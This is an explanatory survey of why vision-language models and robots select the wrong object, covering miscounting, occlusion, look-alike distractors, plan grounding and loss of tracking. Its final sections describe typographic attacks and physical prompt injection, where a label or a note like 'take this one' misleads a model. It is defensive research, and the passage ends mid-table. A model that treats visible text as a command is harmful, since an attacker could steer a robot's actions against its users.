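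A robot that handles several identical objects in turn also changes the row. *MaskHarness-WAM* (2026) concerns objects that only a phrase such as "the third object from the left" can tell apart, and warns that a robot that loses track may miss targets or repeat operations. If a robot removes the first of four mugs and then looks again for the third, it will take the one that was originally fourth. To avoid this, it has to determine which mug is which before it moves any of them.

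### Two mugs, or all the mugs

Any two of the three mugs satisfy "Bring two mugs", so a robot that misses mug C can still bring A and B. If it also counts the jar as a mug, it may bring the jar, which is in three of the six possible pairs. A robot that brings only one mug, or all three, has got the quantity wrong but hasn't mistaken one object for another.

"All the mugs" refers to a specific set, so every mistake in the list matters. If a robot has to put all the mugs in the dishwasher and works from the list A, B, jar, it will leave mug C on the table and wash the sugar jar, even though the total of three is again correct.

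In Spa-Bench's counting task, Tien-Smith and colleagues gave instructions such as "Leave exactly two objects in the bowl", so the robot had to compare the number of objects in the bowl with the number requested. Every VLA failed this task on new combinations. The three fully tested VLAs almost always failed by not acting at all, so the result provides little evidence about how often a counting error makes a robot pick up the wrong object.

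### How a model loses track of separate objects

To count objects, a model must track which features belong to which object. Shown a blue square and a red circle, a model that registers the colours and shapes but not how they pair up may report a blue circle. Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem, and *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) linked it to VLMs' difficulties with counting and visual search. On the invented table, a model might similarly assign a mug's handle to the white jar and count four mugs.

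Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, looked for the cause inside a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They showed it pictures of single coloured letters and compared its internal representations. Letters that shared a colour or a shape had partly similar representations, as if the model represented a green T by combining a general code for green with a general code for T. The pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from shared codes, and at 0.63 with the pattern expected if every combination had its own code.

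Shared codes help a model handle combinations it has never seen, but also make similar objects interfere with each other. When Haputhanthri and colleagues asked the model to find a particular letter among many, its attention went mainly to distractors that had the target's colour or shape. Plain white mugs share nearly all their visual features, so on this account they should be especially hard to tell apart.

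People reduce this interference by attending to one object at a time. To test whether a VLM could learn to do the same, Haputhanthri and colleagues trained two copies of the Qwen model. One learned to state the number of objects directly, and the other to write down each object's coordinates, colour and shape before giving the total. Both copies trained on pictures with at most 10 objects. On pictures with 11 to 15, the first copy's accuracy dropped to 0% at the larger counts, while the second still did well. Listing the objects first also helped with larger counts in real photographs, although both copies had trouble there even with counts they had seen in training.

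The same researchers made a model skip objects. They used Molmo-7B, an open model whose developers had already trained it to point. It attends to one object as it writes each pair of coordinates. When the researchers replaced its attention to one object with attention to a later one, the model continued from the later object and left out everything in between. Replacing it with attention to an earlier object did less damage, because the model then resumed where it had left off. If a model jumps from the first mug in a row to the fourth, it misses the two between them and lists the fourth mug as the second.

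### When the usual number replaces the count

A VLM can also give a familiar total without counting. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of well-known things, such as by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to an Adidas logo. They then asked five VLMs, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, neutral questions such as how many legs the animal had.

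The models made no mistakes on the unaltered pictures. On the altered ones, their average accuracy across seven kinds of test was 17%, and 76% of their answers matched the wrong answer that Vo and colleagues had predicted from common knowledge or the surrounding pattern. They counted animals' legs correctly only 2% of the time. The vision encoders had apparently captured the extra leg, since a simple classifier using their output counted legs correctly 95% of the time. Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy to 38%, which suggests that recognising the scene makes them more likely to give the usual answer.

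Newer models have the same bias. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) made 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal image and a copy that has an unusual number of some clearly visible part. They mostly kept the numbers small so that errors would not come from the difficulty of counting.

| | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 VLMs | 91.6% | 49.5% |
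| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B (best on altered pictures among the models compared in detail) | – | 64.6% |

In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number. The two studies used different pictures and questions, so the rise from 17% to 49.5% doesn't measure progress. Alzahrani and colleagues ran most of their tests with reasoning switched off, but switching it on in four models added only about 4 percentage points. Warning the models that some images might be altered helped by a similar amount.

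These tests concern the parts of a single object. A kitchen table has no usual number of mugs, so this bias probably doesn't affect the invented scene. The risk is greater when objects come in standard sets or fill a regular arrangement, especially if one is missing. Alzahrani and colleagues found that models gave the usual number for 64 to 67% of pictures with a part removed, compared with 22 to 36% with a part added. Vo and colleagues also tested grids in which one cell broke the pattern, and 43% of the answers about that cell followed the pattern instead.

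Suppose a rack has six hooks in a row, with a mug on every hook except the second. The third mug from the left hangs on the fourth hook. A model that treats the rack as full would choose the third hook, which holds the second mug.

### Marking each object before counting

As with spatial relations, the VLM can mark each object with a point, and ordinary code can then count the points, sort them from left to right and take the third. With the faulty list of A, B and the jar, the robot still goes to the jar, but anyone who looks at the marked picture can see that the jar has a point and mug C has none. If the model had returned only its final choice, they could see that the jar was wrong but not that the model had missed C.

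Points improve a model's count most when the model produces them first. In *Molmo and PixMo* (2024), which introduced the Molmo models, a model that pointed before giving the count scored 89.4 on one counting test, while a model that gave the count first scored 81.5. Training with points ordered from top to bottom and left to right also worked better than training with unordered points.

Jia, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Give the Model a Finger*, tried the method on nine existing VLMs without further training. Their program drew a numbered tag at each location a model gave and returned the tagged picture, so that the model could add more tags or answer. The researchers then compared the tags with the true positions of the objects. In one photograph of 25 apples, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite placed 24 tags, all on separate apples, and answered 24. The tagged picture shows which apple it missed.

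| | Missed objects | Repeated tags | Tags away from any object | Correct count without tags | Correct count with tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 14.5 | 1.3 | 12.6 | 88.9% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22.1 | 1.4 | 22.4 | 92.2% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 30.8 | 29.7 | 85.7 | 65.6% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78.0 | 8.1 | 55.2 | 74.4% | 82.2% |

The first three columns give errors per 100 real objects in pictures of dots and in photographs of 8 to 80 things. A tag placed too far from its object counts as both a miss and a tag away from any object, so these figures partly measure how accurately a model places its tags. The last two columns come from photographs of 2 to 10 objects, which are closer to what a robot would see on a kitchen table.

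Tagging made four of the nine models more accurate on those small photographs, but only Qwen3-VL-32B's gain was statistically clear. Haputhanthri and colleagues got much better results from pointing, probably because they trained their models to point. Jia and colleagues found that tags tended to help the models that could already point precisely.

When answering directly, all nine models counted up to four plain dots almost perfectly. A model should therefore be able to count three mugs, and the greater risk on the invented table is probably that it misjudges which objects are mugs. Larger groups are still hard to count, and on the photographs of 8 to 80 objects, the best model gave the exact number only about half the time, with or without tags.

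Marks explain an error only if the model bases its answer on them. Claude Sonnet 5's stated total matched its number of tags in 51% of runs, and Grok 4.5's matched in 37%. A robot should therefore count the points in code and ignore any total the model states. It also shouldn't rely on the model to correct its own marks, because the models in this experiment rarely changed their tags after seeing them.

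### Google DeepMind's tool bench

Google DeepMind uses the same method in its robotics VLMs. Graesser and Xu (2026) explain in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* that the model can use points as an intermediate step in counting. To illustrate this, they gave three models a photograph of tools and asked them to point to several kinds of object, including some that were not in it.

Version 1.6 correctly marked two hammers, one pair of scissors, one paintbrush and six pairs of pliers. It placed no mark for a wheelbarrow or a Ryobi drill, neither of which was in the picture. The previous version, 1.5, miscounted the hammers and paintbrushes, missed the scissors, marked a nonexistent wheelbarrow and was imprecise about the pliers. Gemini 3.0 Flash, the general-purpose model on which Google DeepMind built version 1.6, did almost as well as version 1.6 but was worse at handling the pliers.

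The example shows that marking objects as well as giving a total makes errors easy to spot, such as a missed pair of scissors or an invented wheelbarrow. It is weak evidence of reliability because it is a single picture that the developer chose. Graesser and Xu also report significant improvements in pointing and counting over both older models, but these are also the company's own results.

Version 1.5, at least, has a score on an outside pointing test, Point-Bench, which *PointArena* (2025) introduced. *MolmoPoint* (2026) lists the counting scores as 95.6 for people, 68.5 for Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and 59.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

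Google has since shut down version 1.6 and tells developers to replace it with ER 2, released in July 2026. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), gives no score for pointing or counting and refers readers to the charts in the launch post. In that post, Hansen and Xu present ER 2 mainly as an advance in video understanding, tool use and cooperation between robots. ER 2 may well count better than its predecessor, but the tool-bench example can't show that. A developer who needs a robot to find the third mug should first test ER 2 on rows of mugs.

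## Partly hidden objects and look-alikes

A robot that overlooks mug C behind the cereal box can bring the wrong mug even when it hasn't been asked to count. The box makes C harder to detect, and the other two mugs are plausible substitutes. These causes often act together, because a robot that overlooks a half-hidden mug is less likely to take the wrong object when nothing else on the table resembles a mug.

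### How a visible mug beats a hidden one

Suppose the speaker says, "Bring me the mug farthest from the kettle." The speaker means mug C. In the detector-and-CLIP design that Iranmanesh and Liu tested, with a rule for comparing distances added, the error could develop like this:

1. The detector misses C, or draws a box around it that contains more cardboard than mug.
2. CLIP gives this crop a low score for "mug", say 0.22, which is typical of an object other than the goal.
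3. Mugs A and B are in full view, score about 0.29 and pass the system's threshold of 0.28.
4. The distance rule compares the mugs that are left and picks A.

If C had been the only mug, nothing would have passed the threshold and the robot would have stopped. The threshold doesn't help here, because A and B are also mugs and pass it.

Occlusion can also cause an error even when the detector finds C. If C is the only mug with a blue handle and the box covers the handle, "the mug with the blue handle" no longer matches anything in the image. The system has three white mugs to choose from and will probably pick one in full view, because its crop shows more of the mug.

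This sequence is an inference from how such systems work, and researchers have tested parts of it separately. In *Counting Through Occlusion*, Arib, Akter and colleagues (2025) masked parts of pictures and compared an image encoder's output for each covered region with its output for the same region uncovered. In their visualisations, the two outputs remained clearly separate at every level of the network. They conclude that the encoder represents the covering surface instead of the object behind it. Their masks hid the region completely, so the encoder should lose less information about a mug that is still partly visible.

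*GroundingME* (2025) also provides evidence that a VLM will choose an object when none fits the description. One of the four categories in this 1,005-sample benchmark contains descriptions with a subtle error, which the model should reject. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0% in this category, and fine-tuning it on a mix of matching and non-matching referring expressions raised its score to 27.9%. A robot asked for a completely hidden mug faces much the same problem, because the image contains similar objects but not the right one. The missing wheelbarrow in Google DeepMind's tool-bench example was probably easier to reject, since a workbench is unlikely to hold anything that looks like a wheelbarrow.

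### Counting what a black box covers

*CAPTURe* (Pothiraj, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether VLMs can account for objects that are completely hidden. A black box covers part of a regular arrangement, such as a grid of cups, and the model must give the total number of objects, assuming that the pattern continues behind the box. The benchmark has 924 photographs of 92 kinds of object and 1,250 generated pictures of 5 to 15 dots or squares.

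For a true count $y$ and an answer $\hat{y}$, the percentage error is

$$100 \times \frac{|y-\hat{y}|}{y+\hat{y}}$$

so answering 9 when there are 12 cups gives an error of 3/21, or about 14%. The table shows average errors, and lower is better.

| | Photographs, nothing covered | Photographs, part covered | Generated pictures, nothing covered | Generated pictures, part covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
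| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 14.8% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
| Qwen2-VL | 19.0% | 29.3% | 6.6% | 11.7% |
| Molmo | 25.9% | 32.5% | 8.4% | 17.7% |
| InternVL2 | 26.2% | 32.9% | 16.4% | 17.6% |
| People (100 pictures of each kind) | – | 3.8% | – | 0.9% |

The photographs contain 61 objects on average, and GPT-4o had almost as much trouble counting them when no box hid any of them, so much of the error did not come from occlusion. The effect of occlusion is easier to isolate in the generated pictures, where errors generally rose with the number of hidden objects and depended less on the total number.

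Pothiraj and colleagues also gave the models the objects' coordinates as text. GPT-4o's error on the covered photographs fell from 14.8% to 9.2% when it received the coordinates of the visible objects, and to 2.9% when it also received those of the hidden objects. GPT-4o therefore had trouble both finding the visible objects and working out what was behind the box.

CountGD, a specialised counter that counts only visible objects, did better than the VLMs on the covered photographs. Arib and colleagues later added a module that reconstructs the missing features from the visible surroundings and the description of the target. The module reduced CountGD's average error on CAPTURe's photographs by 29%. A measure that gives more weight to large mistakes barely changed, from 41.6 to 41.3, so the worst miscounts probably remained. The extended counter is also given a map of where the covering object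 is, which a robot would have to work out for itself.

The four VLMs date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. CAPTURe also differs considerably from a robot's usual problem. Mugs on a kitchen table don't form a regular pattern from which a robot could infer a hidden one, so it would have to remember an earlier view or move its camera. Pothiraj and colleagues point out that VLMs already classify single occluded objects accurately. Mug C behind the box might therefore cause little trouble by itself, and the greater danger is that A and B are easier to find.

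### Moving the cereal box first

A robot asked for mug C may correctly pick up the cereal box first to clear the way. C is still its target, so this isn't a wrong-referent error. The robot would make that error if it delivered the box, or if it brought A because A is easier to reach. A monitor that compares only the first object grasped with the object requested can't distinguish these cases, so it also needs information about why the robot is moving the box.

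*Obstruction reasoning for robotic grasping* (2025) tests whether a VLM can work out what to move. In one of its scenes, a yellow propeller blocks a stapler and an orange toy gun blocks the propeller:

$$\text{stapler} \rightarrow \text{propeller} \rightarrow \text{toy gun}$$

Each arrow runs from an object to whatever is in front of it, as seen from the camera. The robot starts at the requested object, the stapler, and follows the arrows until it reaches an object with nothing in front of it. Here that is the toy gun, so the robot should remove it first.

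The paper's dataset, UNOBench, contains 6,255 synthetic scenes of cluttered bins, most of them used for training, and 520 real scenes used only for testing. Together they provide more than 100,000 of these obstruction paths. Human annotators corrected the object descriptions so that each would identify one object in the clutter.

The researchers trained UNOGrasp, a VLM based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on the synthetic scenes. They used worked examples first and then reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how closely the model's list of objects to remove matched the correct list. The table gives results for the real scenes with requests in ordinary language.

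| | Nothing in the way | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 37.7 | 50.5 | 37.1 | 35.2 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, given three examples | 35.1 | 61.4 | 36.8 | 30.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, given three examples | 10.0 | 21.7 | 15.5 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, trained on UNOBench answers | 70.0 | 64.2 | 45.4 | 21.8 |
| UNOGrasp | 70.0 | 71.3 | 47.3 | 40.3 |

The first column gives the percentage of correct answers. The others give an F1 score out of 100, which penalises a model both for naming objects it should leave alone and for omitting objects it should remove. An easy scene has a single obstruction path, while a hard scene has long chains of obstructions or several branching chains.

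The untrained models did surprisingly badly when nothing was in the way. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 often reported an obstruction that wasn't there, which would make a robot move an object for no reason. Giving it examples improved its answers in easy scenes but did not reduce these false reports.

The models also confused objects in their intermediate reasoning steps. When each object in the real scenes had a numbered tag, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 scored 60.8 for identifying which objects blocked which. Without the tags, it had to give names and coordinates, and its score fell to 3.2. Its final answers in easy scenes hardly changed, so the drop concerns the intermediate steps. The paper reports that the coordinates in these steps often did not match the objects named. A controller that used those coordinates could send the arm to the wrong object even if the written reasoning seemed sensible.

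In 30 trials on a real robot arm, the robot had to remove objects in the right order and then grasp the target. UNOGrasp succeeded in 50% of trials, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 in 40% and the untrained Qwen model in 3%. UNOGrasp beat Gemini only in the hard scenes, 40% to 10%, which would be a difference of three trials if the scenes were split evenly by difficulty. UNOGrasp could also fail when objects looked similar or were packed closely together, according to the paper's error analysis.

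### When every candidate is a mug

The word "mug" is enough to tell a mug from a kettle, but not one mug from another. To choose reliably between mugs, a system needs more information about which one the speaker means.

That information may be a small detail, such as a chip in the rim, which is easy to lose in a camera image. With the camera assumed earlier, the image covers a width of 1.2 metres at the distance of mugs A and B. If the image is 640 pixels wide, a one-centimetre chip is about 5 pixels across, less than one 14-pixel patch. The chip doesn't appear at all if it faces away from the robot.

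Position can also distinguish the mugs, as in "the mug left of the kettle", but the choice then depends on spatial relations, which VLMs often get wrong. For "the mug I drank from", the robot needs a record of who used which mug, because two clean white mugs may look the same whoever used them. If the robot keeps no such record, or mixes up the mugs after making it, a sharper image won't help the robot choose.

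Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Ref-Adv*, built a benchmark around this problem. Each image contains at least three objects of the target's category, and one distractor is hard, meaning it matches only part of the description. GPT-4o found the most similar pair in each image and listed their differences. A language model then wrote a description with just enough detail to identify the target. People also wrote some of the descriptions. Three annotators checked every item, and only 18.7% of the model-written descriptions passed.

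Qwen2.5-VL-72B found the right object for 58.3% of Ref-Adv's 5,000 descriptions, compared with 92.7% on RefCOCO, an older benchmark. An answer counts as correct when its box overlaps the true one by at least half, on the measure described for Jung and colleagues' benchmark. The two datasets have almost the same average number of same-category distractors, 3.99 in RefCOCO and 4.01 in Ref-Adv, although many RefCOCO images have only one. The lower score on Ref-Adv is therefore probably mainly because its distractors fit the descriptions more closely and its descriptions contain less detail beyond what is needed to identify the object.

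Dong and colleagues also replaced every description with "the one", which removes all useful information. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was still right 35.1% of the time on RefCOCO but only 21.4% on Ref-Adv, close to the 20% expected from guessing among a target and four distractors. A high score on RefCOCO can therefore partly reflect a model's tendency to choose the kind of object that is usually the answer.

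### Accuracy as look-alikes are added

Dong and colleagues released 1,142 of these cases as Ref-Adv-s and grouped the results by number of distractors. The table shows Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy when it answered directly. The last row gives the chance of picking the right object at random, assuming a perfect bounding box.

| | 2–3 distractors | 4–6 distractors | 7 or more distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
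| 3B | 25.9% | 21.9% | 17.1% |
| 7B | 42.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% |
| 32B | 51.6% | 43.8% | 38.8% |
| 72B | 57.0% | 52.7% | 41.1% |
| Random choice | 25–33% | 14–20% | at most 12.5% |

The 72B model's accuracy drops by about 16 percentage points from the first column to the last. Some of this loss is expected because there are more wrong objects to choose from. Crowded images may also contain smaller objects, which are harder to box accurately. The model still does far better than chance in the most crowded images, so it is using the description to rule out some of the distractors.

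Asking the models to reason first had little effect on overall accuracy, which rose from 48.0 to 50.6% for the 32B model and fell from 54.0 to 52.4% for the 72B model.

Newer models are better, but not by enough for a robot to rely on one answer. Sato, Sanda and colleagues (2026), in *FORUM*, report the following results on the same 1,142 cases:

| | Overlap of at least 0.5 | Overlap of at least 0.9 |
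|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 65.1% | 36.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 64.7% | 30.0% |
| GLM-4.6V | 60.0% | 33.5% |
| Nemotron Omni 30B | 51.5% | 3.6% |

Qwen3.5-397B has more than eleven times as many parameters as Qwen3.6-35B, an open model from a slightly later generation, but scores only about 3 points higher at the looser threshold. A miss doesn't always mean that the model chose the wrong object. Nemotron's score drops steeply at the stricter threshold, which suggests that it often finds the right area but draws a loose box.

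About 40% of these descriptions contain a negation. In one of Sato and colleagues' examples, which describes a car whose colour "is not silver", Nemotron marked the silver car, while Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 marked the right one. A model could make the same mistake with "the mug that isn't next to the kettle" on the kitchen table if it matched "mug", "next to" and "kettle" but ignored "isn't".

Asking the same model again may not help because, as Sato and colleagues explain, a model that has settled on a look-alike tends to choose it again. They found that errors correlated at 0.63 between models from the same family and 0.47 between models from different families. A second model's answer is therefore more independent if the model comes from another developer, although the two will still share many mistakes. Combining Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and Nemotron raised accuracy at the looser threshold to 69.8%,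 about 5 points above Qwen3.6 alone.

### One phrase for four paper cups

Even when all the objects are clearly visible, a system can fail to tell them apart if one model writes the plan and another finds the objects. Suppose a person asks a robot to throw away four paper cups. The planner correctly counts four and writes "pick up the paper cup" four times. A separate grounding model receives each step with the original image, but the wording doesn't specify which cup to pick up.

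If the grounding model always gives the same answer to the same phrase and image, it marks one cup four times. If it instead picked a cup at random at each step, it would cover all four only

$$\frac{4!}{4^4} = \frac{24}{256} \approx 9\%$$

of the time. Taking a new picture after each step helps, since the robot can then pick any cup still on the table. But if the cups already in the bin remain visible, it may go back for one of those. The loss is worse when the cups have different destinations, because then even the first pick can be wrong.

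Microsoft's *GroundedPlanBench* reports a real example with four napkins. A small planner, Qwen3-VL-4B, called each one "napkin on the table", and the grounding model, Embodied-R1, marked the same napkin every time. GPT-5.2 wrote more specific phrases, such as "top-left napkin" and "upper-center napkin", but Embodied-R1 still marked a single napkin for all of them. Adding detail to a plan helps only if the grounding model can match the detail to the right object.

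In the benchmark of that name, Jung and colleagues require a location with every step. It contains 1,009 tasks in 308 real scenes from DROID, a large collection of robot recordings. 345 tasks need 1 to 4 actions, 381 need 5 to 8, and 283 need 9 to 26. A grasp and the placement after it count together, so the model must mark the right object and put the destination point in the right area. If the order doesn't matter, as when all the cups go into one bin, the benchmark accepts any order.

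The table shows the percentage of tasks in which every step was correct when the instructions named the objects explicitly. "Separate" means a planner wrote its plan in words and Embodied-R1 located the objects. "Joint" means the planner gave the locations itself.

| | 1–4 actions | 5–8 actions | 9–26 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, separate | 41.8% | 13.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.2, joint | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
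| Gemini 3 Flash, joint | 67.2% | 52.0% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, separate | 37.3% | 9.1% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, joint | 39.5% | 18.2% | 5.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, joint, with extra training | 58.2% | 33.8% | 21.7% |

The clearest comparison is with Qwen3-VL-4B, which did the planning both ways. Joint planning made little difference to success on short tasks but doubled it on medium and long ones. This fits the explanation that verbal descriptions don't reliably distinguish objects, since longer plans involve more of them. It isn't proof, because Jung and colleagues don't report how many failures involved identical objects.

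GPT-5.2 did much worse when it had to supply the locations itself, so joint planning helps only a model that can already mark objects accurately. In a third method, the planner chose from numbered marks drawn on the image. This should in principle have prevented the napkin mistake, but with Qwen3-VL-4B the method succeeded in only 14.7% of short tasks. Jung and colleagues suspect that overlapping marks made the images too cluttered. UNOBench's tags helped more, perhaps because they came from known object outlines.

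The extra training used 43,000 plans that Jung and colleagues extracted from robot videos with a program. It detected when the gripper closed and reopened, had a VLM name the object being handled, and tracked that object to get its location. The trained models scored highest among the open models, but Gemini 3 Flash scored higher in every column, contrary to Microsoft's description of the trained models as achieving the best results. With the same training, the larger Qwen3-VL-32B succeeded at seven of ten tasks on a real robot, up from one.

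### Losing the bowl partway through a task

A robot that starts with the right object can still switch to another. *World Action Agent* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Gemini 3.7 Flash controls a simulated robot arm through a set of tools. In each of up to 50 turns, the model receives several views of the scene and can search for an object, preview a movement or carry one out.

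In one failed episode, the instruction specified a patterned bowl that was on a cabinet at the start. The instruction never changed, but the VLM lost track of this bowl. By turn 22, it was sending the arm towards the wrong bowl, on the stove, and by turn 41 it was trying to pick up a ramekin.

This can happen partly because the system's search tool looks for a match to a written query in the latest image, so every new search is another chance to choose a different bowl. If each search had a 2% chance of finding the wrong bowl and the robot searched 20 times, it would find the wrong one at least once in about a third of episodes. An instruction can also go out of date. "The bowl on the cabinet" identifies the target at the start, but no longer does if the robot lifts the bowl and drops it on the table.

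Zhang and colleagues chose this episode as one of three failures to examine from a set of 200 episodes, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Other difficulties probably caused more failures. In tests where success depended on the spatial arrangement, the system succeeded in 13.3% of episodes with changed starting positions and 6.7% of those with changed tasks. Adding a library of written and illustrated skills raised these figures to 80.0% and 73.3% with the same VLM. Their examples from this library explain how to grasp and place objects, rather than how to remember which object the instruction referred to.

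To prevent this kind of switch, a robot can identify the bowl once, give it a permanent label and follow its position from image to image. It would search by description again only if it lost the bowl. Recovery is harder when the gripper briefly hides two identical bowls. If neither has moved, the robot can tell them apart by their earlier positions. If the gripper might have pushed both, the robot needs a view from another camera that followed them, or it should ask which is which.

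## Why printed text can override what an object looks like

The sugar jar on the invented table doesn't look like a mug, but its paper label reads "MUG". A robot that can find and keep track of every object may still bring the jar instead of a mug if its VLM gives the label more weight than the shape. The label may be a leftover, a joke, or a deliberate attempt to mislead the robot, which researchers call a typographic attack, but the model processes the letters the same way in each case.

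### How a word raises an object's score

CLIP, the image-text model in the oldest of the three robot designs, scores how well a picture matches a phrase by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, $v$ and $t$. Training raised this score for pictures paired with their own captions and lowered it for mismatched pairs. It did not separate what an object looks like from what is written on it. Web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as a shop's name, so a model that recognizes the letters probably matches captions better than one that doesn't.

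A simplified calculation shows how a label can win. Suppose the captions "a jar" and "a mug" correspond to two vectors, $j$ and $m$, of length 1 and at right angles to each other. The picture of the labelled jar combines a contribution $a$ from its shape with a contribution $b$ from its label:

$$v = a\,j + b\,m$$

$$s_{\text{jar}} = \frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}} \qquad s_{\text{mug}} = \frac{b}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

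Without the label, $b$ is zero and so is the score for "mug". If the label contributes three-quarters as much as the shape, the scores are 0.8 for "jar" and 0.6 for "mug". Once the label contributes more than the shape, "mug" scores higher, although the vector still contains the information that the object is a jar.

In the household robot that Iranmanesh and Liu built, CLIP's answer replaces the detector's if CLIP's score passes a fixed threshold. The word "MUG" on a jar only has to raise the jar's score for "mug" past that threshold, and the robot will treat the jar as a mug.

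The word doesn't have to be on the jar, because CLIP scores everything inside the crop. Nearby text can also lower a real mug's score. The crop around mug C includes part of the cereal box, and its brand name may move C's vector away from "mug".

### How often the written word wins

Goh, Olah and colleagues reported the effect in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), soon after OpenAI developed CLIP. Alec Radford, CLIP's developer, had noticed that the model was learning to read. When the team found that it used text to classify pictures, he suggested studying attacks based on writing.

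In their best-known example, CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten note reading "iPod" as an iPod. The Decoder, a news site about AI, describes another in which dollar signs on a picture of a poodle activated a "financial neuron", and CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank. The researchers used only one fairly small version of CLIP, RN50x4, so the examples showed that the effect existed but not how common it was.

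Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured this effect on a much larger scale. Nine people photographed objects in homes, shops and streets, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word or short phrase. The set has 1,162 photographs, with 660 kinds of object and 206 of these words and phrases. For comparison, the researchers covered the writing in each photograph with the note's colour. A model had to choose between the object's name and the written text, such as "clock" and "taxi".

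Across 99 image-text models, accuracy fell by an average of 26 percentage points when the word was visible, and by as much as 67 points. RN50x4's accuracy fell from 98.2% to 32.9%. Guessing would give 50%, so this model chose the written word about twice as often as the object. A few models improved slightly, but they made many mistakes even without the writing and may never have learned to read well enough to be misled.

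Larger models were no safer, but training data mattered. One CLIP design scored from 68 to 92% on the photographs with visible writing, depending on its training dataset. Accuracy also fell as the note took up more of the picture. A robot that crops tightly around each object may therefore make the problem worse, since the label fills more of the crop than of the whole camera image.

The test offers only two answers, so it can't show whether a model has represented "a clock next to a note reading taxi". Adding a caption such as "a jar with the word mug on it" to the options might prevent some of the errors.

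### The attention heads that carry the text

In the versions of CLIP that divide an image into patches, an extra vector called the class token gathers information from the patches, layer by layer. Its final value supplies $v$. Units called attention heads do the gathering. A head gives each patch $i$ a weight $A_i$ and adds a weighted sum to the class token:

$$o = \sum_i A_i x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the information that the head extracts from patch $i$. If a head gives most of its weight to patches with letters on them, it mainly adds information about the writing.

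In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) looked for heads of this kind in five CLIP models. They first trained simple classifiers to recover either the object or the written word from the class token at each layer. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the final layer, the classifiers identified the written word more than 99% of the time.

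To find the heads responsible, the researchers added text at a known position in 10,000 photographs and measured the share of each head's attention that went there:

$$\text{text share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{text}} A_i}{\sum_i A_i}$$

They then switched off heads one at a time, starting with those that had the highest share. A head stayed off only if this improved accuracy on pictures with misleading text, and accuracy on ordinary pictures could not fall by as much as one percentage point. The procedure selected 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest model and 29 of the 288 in the next largest. Across the five models, it selected between 4.5 and 10.1% of the heads.

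Another experiment supports the view that these heads cause the errors. Misleading words had less effect when Hufe and colleagues shifted the heads' attention away from the patches, and more effect when they shifted it toward the patches. In the smallest model, the head with the highest text share was more active on ordinary photographs with watermarks or copyright tags, so it also responds to text that isn't meant to mislead.

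### SigLIP has the same weakness, to a lesser degree

Several VLAs, including OpenVLA, process images with the SigLIP encoder. Like CLIP, SigLIP learns from pictures and captions, but its training scores each picture-caption pair separately, while CLIP's compares each picture with many captions at once. In either kind of training, words visible in a picture can help match it to its caption.

| | Writing covered | Writing visible |
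|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP, ViT-L/14, larger images | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| CLIP, ViT-B/16, trained on LAION-2B | 98.7% | 69.2% |
| SigLIP, ViT-B/16 | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| SigLIP, SO400M/14 | 99.7% | 84.1% |

Westerhoff and colleagues tested fifteen models on their photographs. Eleven SigLIP models trained on the WebLI dataset lost 10 to 18 points, and four related models trained on other data lost 21 to 27. Where they could compare SigLIP and CLIP on the same training data, SigLIP averaged 75.8% and CLIP 69.0%. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) also describes both encoders as vulnerable.

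A VLA passes the encoder's output to a much larger network, which may give the writing more or less weight. The encoder's score therefore isn't enough to tell how often the arm would go to the jar. Measuring that requires an experiment with a robot.

### Writing as a label and writing as an instruction

*QuISE* (2026) distinguishes two ways writing can mislead a VLM. The model may use the word as evidence of what the object is, and so identify a jar labelled "mug" as a mug. It may also treat the writing as an instruction. If a note on the jar reads "take this one", the model might correctly recognise the jar but still mark it as the object to fetch.

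CLIP can only mislabel an object, because it returns a score and doesn't carry out instructions. A VLM passes information from the image to the same language model that processes the user's request. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, warn that such a model may treat any visible text as a command without checking where it came from.

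Whether a robot can catch an error depends on whether the VLM treated the printed text as an instruction or as evidence of what the object is. If the VLM chooses a jar instead of a mug, the robot can ask it to name the object it chose. A VLM that followed the text as an instruction would answer "jar", which would expose the error. If it used the label as evidence, it would answer "mug", and the check would pass.

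Westerhoff and colleagues measured labelling errors in VLMs by asking which of two things a photograph showed:

| | Writing covered | Writing visible |
|---|---|---|
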